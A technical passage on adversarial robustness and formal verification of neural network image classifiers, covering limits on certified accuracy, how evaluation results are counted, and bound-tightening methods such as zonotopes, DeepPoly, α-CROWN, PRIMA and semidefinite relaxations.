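The score is 0 if everyone agrees with the assigned label, 1 if another label is equally popular, and 2 if everyone agrees on a different label. An image labelled "cat" that 60% of people call a cat and 40% a dog scores 0.8. The data come from CIFAR-10H, a collection of human judgements on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. More than 80% of the images score below 0.1, and about 2% score above 0.7. (The paper also counts some 400 images above 1.2, which cannot be right if only about 200 are above 0.7.)

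Classifiers are more likely to misclassify the disputed images. For leading robust models, the average score of the misclassified images is between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set. Zhang and Evans use this to estimate how robust a classifier could be when each pixel may change by up to 8/255 of the brightness scale. They search for a set of images that could be a classifier's mistakes and that has as few other images as possible within that distance. The set must contain at least 8% of the images and have an average score of at least 0.17. They estimate that robustness is at most about 82%, compared with 90% if the search ignores the human labels. The best model at the time reached 66% under attack.

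The 82% limit applies only to classifiers with an error rate of at least 8% whose errors are mostly on disputed images. A more accurate classifier could exceed it. The search is also heuristic, and if it missed a better set, the true limit for these classifiers is higher.

Zhang and Evans also tested the effect of abstaining on the 2% of images with scores above 0.7. For one model, accuracy under attack rose from 59.5% on all images to 60.4% on the remaining ones. Abstaining on a different 2% could have raised it to at most 60.7%. But the scores come from human annotators, so a deployed system would need another way to estimate them for new images.

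Zhang and Sun calculate an upper limit on certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right and a verifier proves robust. They start from the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve when the same input can belong to different classes. They first estimate the density of each class over the space of images, then spread each density over the perturbation region, because robustness requires neighbouring inputs to share a label. They then assign each point its most probable label and count as lost all points that a perturbation could move across a boundary between labels, plus the expected errors among the remaining points.

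For CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, this gives a ceiling of 67.49%. Zhang and Sun report that the best certified result rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. On Moons, an artificial two-dimensional dataset whose distribution is known exactly, the ceiling is 85.72% and their trained network reached 84.24%.

If the ceiling holds, even a verifier with exact bounds could not exceed it on CIFAR-10. But the ceiling depends on density estimates, which are rough for images with 3,072 numbers each. The formula also weighs points by the spread-out distribution instead of the original one, which can make the ceiling too low. Suppose two equally common classes are spread evenly over [−1.1, −0.1] and [0.1, 1.1], and the radius is 0.1. A classifier that splits at 0 is robust and correct on all inputs except the two endpoints nearest 0, which have probability zero, but the formula gives a ceiling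 of 97.5%. So 67.49% is better read as an estimate than as a proven limit.

Researchers also dispute how much classes of real images overlap. Zhang and Sun acknowledge an argument that the classes in real datasets are well separated, which would make the Bayes error less important. They reply that photographs lose information and that annotators disagreed on more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images they relabelled. Such disagreement shows that some labels are uncertain, but not how many images lie within 2/255 of an image from another class.

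## How ambiguous answers lower the certified fraction

An input with an ambiguous output never counts towards certified accuracy, whether the ambiguity is real or spurious. To see how much certified accuracy the loose bounds might be costing, we can sort the test inputs into four groups. Here is an invented example with 1,000 inputs:

| Group | Result | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | wrong label on the unchanged input | 50 |
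| Certified | right label, with a proof that it holds throughout the region | 700 |
| Falsified | right label, but a counterexample in the region | 100 |
| Undecided | right label, with neither a proof nor a counterexample | 150 |

The network's ordinary accuracy is 95% and its certified accuracy is 70%. Its true robust accuracy, the share of inputs it classifies correctly throughout their regions, is between 70% and 85%. It is at least 70% because the proofs are sound, and it would be 85% if all 150 undecided inputs were robust. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) likewise treats the verified share as a lower bound on the true one.

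A verifier that only computes bounds would return an ambiguous output for all 250 falsified and undecided inputs. The ambiguity is real for the 100 falsified inputs and may be real or spurious for the 150 undecided inputs.

Instead of the four groups, many papers report accuracy under attack, which is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which an attack finds no counterexample. Here it is 85%, and subtracting the certified accuracy gives the undecided share, 15%. If the verifier finds counterexamples that the attack missed, the difference is larger than the undecided share.

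### Right answers and stable answers

Some evaluations count every prediction that a verifier proves stable, right or wrong. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, define certified robustness this way and note that it can exceed accuracy. If the verifier in the example also proved 30 of the 50 wrong answers stable, the share of predictions proved stable would be 73%. For a network that answers 7 for every image, that share is 100%, but its certified accuracy is 10% if the ten digits are equally common.

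The stable share exceeds certified accuracy by at most the error rate, so the distinction matters little for a network that is right 99% of the time, but it matters more on harder tasks. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) also defines robustness as an unchanged answer, and some of its networks detect frost in images of Mars with an accuracy of about 84%. At the smallest radius reported, a leading verifier called α,β-CROWN proved an average of 77.3% of predictions stable. Up to about 16 percentage points of this could be predictions that are stable but wrong.

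The certified fraction also depends on the denominator. Dividing the 700 certified inputs by the 950 correctly classified ones gives 73.7%. Dividing by the 850 inputs outside the undecided group gives 82.4%, but hides the verifier's failures. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which applies α,β-CROWN to parts of networks called circuits, excludes cases that the verifier could not decide within 45 seconds. These made up between 1% and 5% of cases in its main experiments, so the effect there is small. With 5% undecided, excluding them would raise a share of 70% to 73.7%.

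### Why two candidates cost as much as ten

Certification has only two outcomes for each input, proved or not proved. Suppose the verifier analyzes an image of a 7 and rules out every label except 7 and 1. To certify the image, it needs a positive lower bound on all nine margins of label 7, but it has only eight. The image adds nothing to certified accuracy, just as if all ten labels were still candidates. Competitions also give "unknown" results zero points.

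Certified accuracy therefore doesn't show how close the verifier came to a single answer. In the example, it would be 70% whether the 250 ambiguous outputs had two candidates each or ten.

Certification is harder with more classes because more margins must be proved positive. Suppose a verifier could prove each margin with 99% probability, independently of the others. It would certify about 91% of inputs with 10 classes, 66% with 43 and 14% with 200. Real margins aren't independent, since loose bounds in an early layer affect many of them at once, so the certified fraction should fall less steeply in practice.

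Lorenz and colleagues tested networks on German traffic signs from 43 classes. A network with standard training classified 92.1% of the signs correctly, but the verifier proved only 46.7% of its predictions stable at radius 0.005 and 18.7% at 0.01. For handwritten digits, it proved 97.2% stable at 0.01. The number of classes may explain some of the difference, but the traffic signs are also colour photographs taken in varying light, and the network used for them was convolutional.

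### The radius and the MNIST baselines

A larger radius makes both real and spurious ambiguity more likely. How quickly the certified fraction falls depends heavily on how the network was trained, as the MNIST results from Lorenz and colleagues show. Their networks have four fully connected layers, and their verifier uses linear bounds. Pixel brightness ranges from 0 to 1, so a radius of 0.05 is about 13 of the usual 255 grey levels.

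| Training | Accuracy | Stable at 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.3% | 97.2% | 87.5% | 51.9% | 18.9% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial | 98.7% | 97.8% | 92.1% | 70.4% | 34.4% | 10.9% |
| Certified | 98.8% | 98.3% | 97.3% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 94.8% |

Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training data, while certified training also rewards the network for having tight bounds. Lorenz and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius, so the figures in a row come from different networks. The table gives stable shares, from which we can estimate certified accuracy because the error rates are low. At radius 0.05, certified accuracy is about 1.8–3.5% with ordinary training and about 93.6–94.8% with certified training.

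These figures count only proofs, so they don't show how much of the ambiguity is real and how much is spurious. At radius 0.05, the verifier failed to prove stability for 96.5% of the ordinary network's predictions. The network might change its answer within that radius for nearly all of these inputs or for very few. Comparing the rows doesn't help, because certified training changes both how the network behaves and how tightly a verifier can bound it.

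The comparison shows that a network of the same size can be accurate and provably stable on almost all of the digits, so the digits themselves are not the obstacle. Some of the ordinary network's ambiguity may also be spurious. In *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability*, Durand (2025) observes that over-approximations tend to be imprecise, especially for networks trained without robustness in mind.

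### The undecided share in 2026

Recent evaluations come closer to separating the two kinds of ambiguity. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six networks built with certified training. α,β-CROWN, which won that year's competition, had up to 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images for each network. The images came from CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a collection of somewhat larger photographs in 200 classes.

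Ladner and colleagues report the accuracy, the certified accuracy and the share of timeouts, which are enough to calculate the sizes of the four groups. A misclassified image is its own counterexample, so the verifier should time out only on correctly classified images. The falsified share is therefore the accuracy minus the certified accuracy and the share of timeouts.

| Images and radius | Network | Misclassified | Certified | Falsified | Undecided |
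|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 16.46% | 66.04% | 10.92% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 14.63% | 60.28% | 10.76% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 42.81% | 35.49% | 20.36% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 42.26% | 34.60% | 21.82% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 58.79% | 27.81% | 11.04% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 58.11% | 28.35% | 9.53% | 4.01% |

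Most of the lost certified accuracy in these networks comes from misclassified images and from perturbations that change the answer, not from loose bounds. The standard network misclassifies 42.81% of the unperturbed images, and perturbations within radius 8/255 change its answer on another 20.36%. A perfect verifier could therefore raise its certified accuracy at that radius from 35.49% to at most 36.83%.

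The undecided group matters more for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, but its true robust accuracy lies between 66.04% and 72.62%, while the wide network's lies between 60.28% and 74.61%. Because these ranges overlap, the wide network may be the more robust of the two despite its lower certified accuracy.

The undecided share is smaller at the larger radius. A separate network was trained for each radius, and training for a larger radius probably makes a network's bounds tighter, which also contributes to the drop in accuracy from about 84% to 57%.

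Results for accuracy under attack are similar. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) train a "teacher" network adversarially, then train a "student" with the same architecture to match the teacher's scores while keeping its own interval bounds tight. They attack both networks with AutoAttack, a widely used set of strong attacks, and verify them with α,β-CROWN.

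| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | student | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

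The gap between the last two columns is 0.85 to 3.31 points for the students, but almost all of the accuracy under attack for the teachers. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) also reports that verifiers can't certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time, despite steady progress in verification.

The zeros come from only ten images per teacher, though. Melis and colleagues stopped when the verifier had proved none of the ten within 1,000 seconds each. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a comparison of certified training methods, uses the same shortcut. If the ten images were a random sample, zero out of ten would rule out a certified accuracy above about 26% at 95% confidence, but 10% would still be possible. Even at 26%, most of the images that survive the attack on the CIFAR-10 teacher at 2/255 would remain undecided.

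A network with a small gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can still perform worse than one with a larger gap. One CIFAR-10 network in *CTBENCH*, trained purely on interval bounds for a radius of 2/255, has a certified accuracy of 55.99% and an accuracy under attack of 56.10%, so almost no images are undecided, but it classifies only 67.49% of unchanged images correctly. Another network, trained on a mixture of attacks and interval bounds, has a gap of 3.28 points but is better on all three measures, with 78.82% accuracy on unchanged images, 67.69% under attack and 64.41% certified.

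Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can also rank networks in opposite orders. Melis and colleagues compared their method with De Palma's, which trains the student to match the teacher's last hidden layer instead of its scores. With the same teacher and verifier on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma's method had higher accuracy under attack (69.97% against 68.38%) but lower certified accuracy (59.80% against 65.20%). De Palma's network could still be the more robust one, because about 10% of its test inputs withstood the attack but were not certified.

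Neither measure shows how many undecided inputs are robust, though some can be. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) constructs networks and regions whose robustness is mathematically proven in advance. Some verifiers timed out on these, and several wrongly reported counterexamples.

The subtraction also requires both figures to refer to the same perturbation region. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists a CIFAR-10 network with 68.8% accuracy under attack and 70.6% certified accuracy, which would be impossible if both used the same region. The attack may change every colour value by up to 2/255. The proof covers only changes with a Euclidean length of at most 36/255, but changing all 3,072 values by 2/255 gives a length of about 111/255.

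### The choice of test inputs

Verification is slow, so many evaluations use only part of a test set. With 100 randomly chosen inputs and a true certified fraction near 50%, the sampling error is about 10 percentage points in either direction at 95% confidence. With 10,000 inputs, it is about 1 point.

Le and Cao trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their random seeds. The networks' accuracies were almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. But at radius 0.007, the provably stable share of the first 100 test images averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points. Sampling error can't explain this spread, because every network was tested on the same images.

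This may be partly because Le and Cao chose radii at which the share falls steeply. The average fell from 81.6% at radius 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so a small difference between networks can have a large effect. They also stopped training once a network reached 99.4% accuracy, and some networks may have trained longer than others. The verifier had five minutes per image, so the results don't show whether the weaker networks were less robust or just harder to verify.

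Le and Cao then split the 100 images into two halves to see whether networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. For MNIST, the correlation was at least 96%, but for the Mars images it was as low as 31%. When the best of several networks is chosen on one small test set, its score there can therefore be a misleading guide to how it will do on new inputs.

Larger evaluations have a similar problem. According to Kaulen and colleagues, researchers in certified training commonly choose the training settings that give the best results on the test set. When Kaulen and colleagues instead chose settings using images held back from the training data, the resulting CIFAR-10 networks had worse combinations of accuracy and certified accuracy in almost every case. Published figures therefore likely overstate how well networks do on new images.

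Results on competition benchmarks need even more careful interpretation because the designers often choose difficult inputs on purpose. Ladner and colleagues' competition took 60 test cases from the six networks in the table above. Of these, 18 (30%) had timed out in the full evaluation, compared with 5% of all the images. The share of these cases that a verifier solves is therefore a poor estimate of the networks' certified accuracy.

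### The time limit and the verifier

A longer time limit never lowers certified accuracy, because it can only move inputs out of the undecided group, but it can require a lot of computation. For the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, the 1,433 timeouts alone take about 400 hours if the verifier processes images one at a time.

The last few minutes spent verifying each image often add little to certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues reduced the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image for two groups of CIFAR-10 networks, which cut total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours for one group and from 1,585 to 227 hours for the other. Certified accuracy was somewhat lower with the shorter limit, but mostly the same networks ranked highest. For TinyImageNet, they needed a limit of 250 seconds.

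The choice of verifier can matter far more. Kaulen and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network using a published recipe for radius 2/255 and verified it with linear bounds alone, without splitting the problem into smaller cases. Its certified accuracy was 50.09% and its accuracy under attack was 68.76%, so almost 19% of the images were undecided.

The published results for the original network show that much of this ambiguity is spurious. Linear bounds alone certified 51.35% of the test images, while a complete verifier certified 63.24%. So for at least 11.89% of the images, the network was robust but the bounds were too loose to prove it. For the corresponding network at radius 8/255, the complete verifier raised certified accuracy by only 0.8 points, from 34.64% to 35.44%.

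## Tighter bounds for a given network

A verifier can remove some spurious ambiguity by using a more precise abstract domain, without changing the network or the perturbation region. Such a domain keeps relations between neurons that intervals discard. The shape it uses to cover each unstable ReLU determines how much precision it gains and the computation it needs.

### Zonotopes

Zonotopes keep these relations by sharing noise terms. Lemesle and colleagues turn an input box into a zonotope by giving each input its own noise term, so a pixel between l and u becomes (l + u)/2 + ((u − l)/2)ε. Affine layers only scale and add these expressions, which loses no precision.

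Unstable ReLUs need an approximation. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, criticise AI2's method of cutting the shape and covering the parts again as slow and imprecise. Their verifier, DeepZ, uses a formula instead. If the ReLU's input a lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u, DeepZ replaces the output with

λa + μ + με, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)),

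and ε is a new noise term. This expression covers the strip between two parallel lines of slope λ, one through (0, 0) and the other through (l, 0) and (u, u). A flatter strip would have the area (1 − λ)u(u − l) and a steeper one λ(−l)(u − l). Both areas are smallest at DeepZ's value of λ.

In the threshold example, the two ReLUs become

h₁ = 0.5z + 0.25 + 0.25ε₁

h₂ = 0.25z + 0.0625 + 0.1875ε₂.

The first score is h₁ − 2h₂. The z terms cancel, leaving 0.125 + 0.25ε₁ − 0.375ε₂, which lies in [−0.5, 0.75], whereas intervals gave [−1, 1]. The verifier can now certify label 2 for any t above 0.75, but at t = 0.7 the output is still ambiguous.

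### A support vector machine

The gain can be much larger, as in Ranzato and Zanella's two-label classifier, for which intervals give no label on a small square around (5, 1). The classifier is a support vector machine that stores four points. To compute the score, it squares the dot product of the input with each stored point, multiplies each square by a weight, and adds the four results and a constant.

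On the square, x₁ lies in [4, 6] and x₂ in [0, 2], so the dot product with the first stored point, (8, 7), lies in [32, 62] and its square in [1024, 3844]. All four squares grow with x₁, but two have positive weights and two have negative ones, so most of this growth cancels in the total. Interval arithmetic treats the squares as independent, so it does not capture this cancellation and gives wide bounds of [−9.23, 12.74].

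Ranzato and Zanella's reduced affine forms are zonotopes of fixed length. They have one noise term for each input and one extra term, εᵣ, which collects all the approximation errors. With x₁ = 5 + ε₁ and x₂ = 1 + ε₂, the first dot product is 47 + 8ε₁ + 7ε₂. Squaring it gives the linear terms 752ε₁ and 658ε₂, and the quadratic remainder goes into the centre and εᵣ. After weighting, the four coefficients of ε₁ are about 0.40, −3.48, −0.61 and 3.00, which add up to only −0.68. The total becomes

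1.635 − 0.681ε₁ + 0.001ε₂ + 0.753εᵣ,

which lies in [0.20, 3.07], so the verifier returns +1. The largest remaining uncertainty comes from εᵣ, because the errors it collects add up and never cancel.

### One line below and one above

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presents the verifier DeepPoly. For each neuron, DeepPoly stores an interval, along with a lower and an upper linear bound in terms of earlier neurons. To bound a neuron, it substitutes the bounds of earlier neurons into the neuron's formula, layer by layer, until only the inputs are left.

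In a small example from the paper, two inputs range over [−1, 1], and a neuron adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The true maximum of the sum is 2. Each ReLU lies in [0, 2], so interval analysis gives an upper bound of 4. DeepPoly's upper bounds for the two ReLUs are 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 and 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1. Adding them gives x₁ + 2, which is at most 3.

For an unstable ReLU with input a and output h, the upper bound is the top edge of the triangle from earlier:

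h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

The triangle has two lower edges, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a. DeepPoly keeps only one, because keeping both could make the number of constraints grow rapidly during the analysis. It picks the one that leaves the smaller area, which is h ≥ 0 if u ≤ −l and h ≥ a otherwise.

CROWN, published in 2018, also uses one lower and one upper line. Salman, Yang and colleagues explain in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) that CROWN and DeepPoly can verify more than DeepZ because their two lines may have different slopes.

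The threshold example is an exception. The second ReLU's input lies in [−1.5, 0.5], so DeepPoly selects the lower bound h₂ ≥ 0. The first ReLU's upper bound is 0.5z + 0.5. Together, these bounds give N₁ ≤ 0.5z + 0.5, which reaches 1 at z = 1. This is no better than the interval bound and worse than the zonotope's 0.75.

### Choosing the slope

For any slope α between 0 and 1, h ≥ αa is a sound lower bound, so the lower line doesn't have to be an edge of the triangle. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses gradient-based optimisation to find the slopes that give the best final bound, a method now called α-CROWN. Since every slope in this range is sound, the verifier can stop the search at any point and still have a valid bound.

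With h₂ ≥ α(z − 0.5), the bound in the threshold example becomes

N₁ ≤ (0.5 − 2α)z + 0.5 + α.

Its largest value over z in [−1, 1] is 1 − α if α is at most 0.25 and 3α otherwise, so the best choice is α = 0.25, which gives 0.75.

DeepPoly's rule fails here because it minimises the area around a single neuron rather than tightening the bound on the score. Its shape for the second ReLU has an area of 0.5. The shape with slope 0.25 has a larger area, 0.75, but gives a better bound because its slope cancels the z from the first ReLU. The best slopes also depend on which quantity is being bounded. The lower bound on N₁ depends on the first ReLU's slope, and setting that slope to 0.5 raises the bound from −1 to −0.5.

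A verifier could instead keep the whole triangle for every ReLU and use a linear-programming solver to compute the bound. If both methods start from the same intervals for the ReLU inputs, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program. Xu and colleagues point out that α-CROWN can give a tighter bound when it also optimises the slopes used to compute those intervals, which the linear program treats as fixed. α-CROWN also runs efficiently on graphics processors, unlike standard linear-programming solvers.

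### The limit on relaxing neurons one at a time

No choice of slopes brings the threshold bound below 0.75, because the triangles themselves allow that value. Salman and colleagues prove that this kind of limit applies to a class of methods that includes DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly. The same limit applies to methods that solve the dual problem, a related optimisation problem whose solutions also give valid bounds.

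To see how much this matters in practice, they computed the best possible single-neuron bounds by solving linear programs for every neuron in a network. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. They report upper and lower bounds on the error rate under perturbation, and the certified accuracies below are 100% minus these bounds. The networks classify MNIST digits and have two hidden layers of 100 neurons each.

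| Training and radius | Fast linear bounds | Best single-neuron bounds | Exact solver, one hour per image | Not disproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 24.15% | 34.30% | 51.33% | 79.57% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 28.66% | 38.41% | 65.63% | 83.75% |
| Certified, 0.1 | 81.68% | 82.76% | 85.55% | 85.55% |

For the adversarially trained network, the exact solver certified 27 percentage points more images than the best single-neuron bounds. At least 27% of the images therefore have spurious ambiguity that no single-neuron method can remove. For the network with certified training, the gap is below 3 percentage points, so the limit has little effect there.

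Salman and colleagues also compared the largest radius each method could certify with the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the certified radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller. Some of that gap could be because the attack missed closer counterexamples, but the exact solver's results in the table don't have this weakness.

### Relaxing several neurons together

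A verifier can pass the limit by adding constraints that involve several neurons at once. In the threshold example, two such constraints hold for every z in [−1, 1]:

h₁ − h₂ ≤ 0.5 and h₁ ≥ 2h₂.

Since h₂ is never negative, the first implies that N₁ = h₁ − 2h₂ is at most 0.5. The second implies that N₁ is at least 0. This gives the true range, [0, 0.5], so the verifier now certifies label 2 at t = 0.7. Apart from possible ties at t = 0 and t = 0.5, the output is ambiguous only when the network really assigns both labels within the input region.

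Both constraints come from the convex hull of all the points (z, h₁, h₂) that the network can produce, which is the smallest convex set that contains them. A linear function reaches its maximum over a convex hull at one of the original points, so if a network has one hidden layer, the hull of its inputs and all its ReLU outputs gives exact bounds on the scores.

Computing this hull takes exponential time in the number of neurons, so verifiers work with small groups. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) typically uses groups of three to five neurons. A layer of 100 neurons has 161,700 possible groups of three, so PRIMA selects only some of them and limits their overlap. For each group of k neurons, it bounds the possible inputs with 3ᵏ − 1 linear constraints, or 26 for three neurons and 242 for five. It splits the bounded region where the ReLU inputs cross zero, approximates the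 hull of the outputs, and adds the constraints from this approximation to a linear program.

Müller and colleagues report verifying up to 14% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, up to 30% more on sigmoid networks, and up to 34% more on tanh networks.

*PRIMA* also describes a way past the limit without grouping neurons, which is to relax a ReLU together with the affine function that feeds it. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) can be relaxed over inputs in [−1, 1]. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the sum is 0, and the triangle allows any output from 0 to 1. The convex hull over both inputs allows only the true output, 0, because this point is a corner of the input box. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) builds a fast verifier on a tightened single-neuron relaxation of this kind, and the verifier beat the best possible method subject to Salman and colleagues' limit. This relaxation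 would not help in the threshold example, because each ReLU there has only one input.

Joint relaxations have a limit of their own. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that even a verifier that computes the exact hull of every layer can fail. In their example, two inputs in [−1, 1] feed the ReLUs

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

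and later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The network can produce the points (2, 0) and (0, 2), but if u₁ and u₂ are both positive, their sum is at most 1. The smallest possible final output is therefore 1. The convex hull also contains (1, 1), halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2), where the output would be 0. Relaxing the later layers cannot remove this impossible point, so the lower bound is at most 0.

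The error can be arbitrarily large for other networks, and the result still holds if the verifier relaxes any fixed number of consecutive layers together. Mao and colleagues also show that a joint relaxation can be made exact by rewriting the network as an equivalent one with additional ReLUs or by dividing the input region into convex pieces. Rewriting the network this way can't make single-neuron relaxations exact.

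### Semidefinite relaxations

Semidefinite relaxations link all the neurons at once through their products. They start from an exact description of a ReLU with input a and output h:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ a and h(h − a) = 0.

The last equation forces h to be either 0 or a, but it is difficult to handle because it contains products of unknowns. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains the standard solution. The verifier collects the unknowns and the number 1 in a vector v and introduces a matrix M to stand for all their products, vvᵀ. The constraints are then linear in the entries of M.

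A matrix M of the form vvᵀ has rank 1 and is positive semidefinite, meaning that wᵀMw ≥ 0 for every vector w. The relaxation drops the rank condition but still requires M to be positive semidefinite. M can then be read as a table of products averaged over many points instead of taken at one point. These averages must be consistent with each other, which prevents the neurons from taking their worst values independently.

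Semidefinite verification uses a matrix with about n² entries for n neurons. Standard solvers, called interior-point methods, take time proportional to n³ for each step. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, put the practical limit of semidefinite verification at about 10,000 neurons, even with the best solvers and hardware acceleration.

### The doubly non-negative relaxation

*(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, August 2026) uses a tighter version of the semidefinite relaxation. It splits each ReLU input into a positive part and a negative part, at least one of which is 0. Both parts are non-negative, so their products are too. The doubly non-negative relaxation therefore requires every entry of the matrix to be at least 0, in addition to the semidefinite condition.

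This is enough to prove the exact upper bound in the threshold example. Let p and q be the positive and negative parts of z, and r and s those of z − 0.5. The first score is then p − 2r, which equals 0.5 − (s − q) − r. Multiplying the equation p − q − r + s = 0.5 by s and by q, and using pq = 0 and rs = 0, gives

0.5(s − q) = (s − q)² + ps + qr.

In the relaxation, the semidefinite condition keeps the square non-negative, and the new condition does the same for ps and qr. So s − q is at least 0, and N₁ is at most 0.5. The ordinary semidefinite relaxation doesn't require ps and qr to be non-negative, so this proof doesn't work for it.

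Zhang and colleagues tested the relaxation on 100 random networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output. Their method matched the exact answer in 95% of cases. In further tests, the ordinary semidefinite bounds became looser as the networks grew wider and deeper, while the doubly non-negative relaxation itself was exact in all but two cases.

These results come from very small networks with random weights, and trained networks may behave differently. Solving the relaxation directly also takes a lot of memory. In a timing test, the interior-point solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons each. Zhang and colleagues instead write the matrix as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns, so the number of unknowns grows in proportion to n.

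This makes the problem much smaller, but no longer convex. A solver may stop at a local minimum above the global one, and treating this value as a lower bound on the margin could certify a network that is not robust. The method therefore searches for a certificate that the minimum is global. It found no false certificates, but the search currently requires solving another semidefinite program of the full size. Until someone finds a search that takes less computation, the complete method scales no better than the direct one.

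### Perturbations of limited Euclidean length

Hybrid methods have brought some of the benefits of semidefinite relaxations to larger networks, mainly for perturbations of limited Euclidean length, where the region is a ball rather than a box. Methods such as α-CROWN build their linear bounds over boxes, and the corners of a box around a ball of radius ρ in n dimensions are √n·ρ from the centre. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 colour values, that is about 55 times the radius.

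SDP-CROWN starts with the line that α-CROWN would use for the box, then uses a semidefinite argument to raise the line's constant term as far as possible while keeping the line a valid lower bound over the ball. This adds one parameter per layer instead of n². Chiu, Chen and colleagues tested it on a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. SDP-CROWN gave a certified accuracy of 63.5%, compared with 2.5% for α-CROWN.

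That network's training had limited how quickly its outputs could change, which favours SDP-CROWN. A weight matrix turns a ball into a stretched and tilted ellipsoid, which SDP-CROWN encloses in an ellipsoid aligned with the axes. Without such training, the enclosure can be far too wide in some directions.

Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, keep the tilted shape and optimise the slopes of the lines as well as their constants. Solving the full semidefinite condition for this shape would be too slow, so they replace it with a stricter condition that is easier to check. They report the following certified accuracies for networks without the special training:

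| Images and radius | Training | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | New method | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.15 | ordinary | 3% | 42% | 69% | 98% |
| MNIST, 0.25 | adversarial | 0% | 33% | 90.5% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ordinary | 5% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 32/255 | adversarial | 0.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 32/255 | adversarial, second network | 0.5% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 53% |

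The new method took about 4 to 25 seconds per image, versus about 2.5 for α-CROWN. It certified a share of images 17 to 57.5 percentage points higher than the best earlier method did, even counting methods that split the problem into cases. But 8 to 29% of the images withstood the attack without being certified, so much of the ambiguity may still be spurious. The gains also don't carry over directly to the usual per-pixel limit, where the region is already a box.

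### Computing cost and network size

From cheapest to most expensive, the methods run roughly as follows. The sizes are examples from the papers, not hard limits.

| Method | Main cost | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | about two operations for each one in the network | up to millions of neurons |
| Zonotopes | every value carries a list of noise terms, which grows with each unstable ReLU | 88,500 neurons (DeepZ) |
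| Linear bounds with fixed slopes | every neuron needs a pass back to the input | up to millions of neurons |
| Linear bounds with optimised slopes | many such passes, one or more for each optimisation step | about 65,000 neurons in the tests above |
| Joint relaxations | convex hulls for many groups, then a linear program | over 100,000 neurons (PRIMA) |
| Semidefinite relaxations | about n² unknowns and n³ time per step | about 10,000 neurons |

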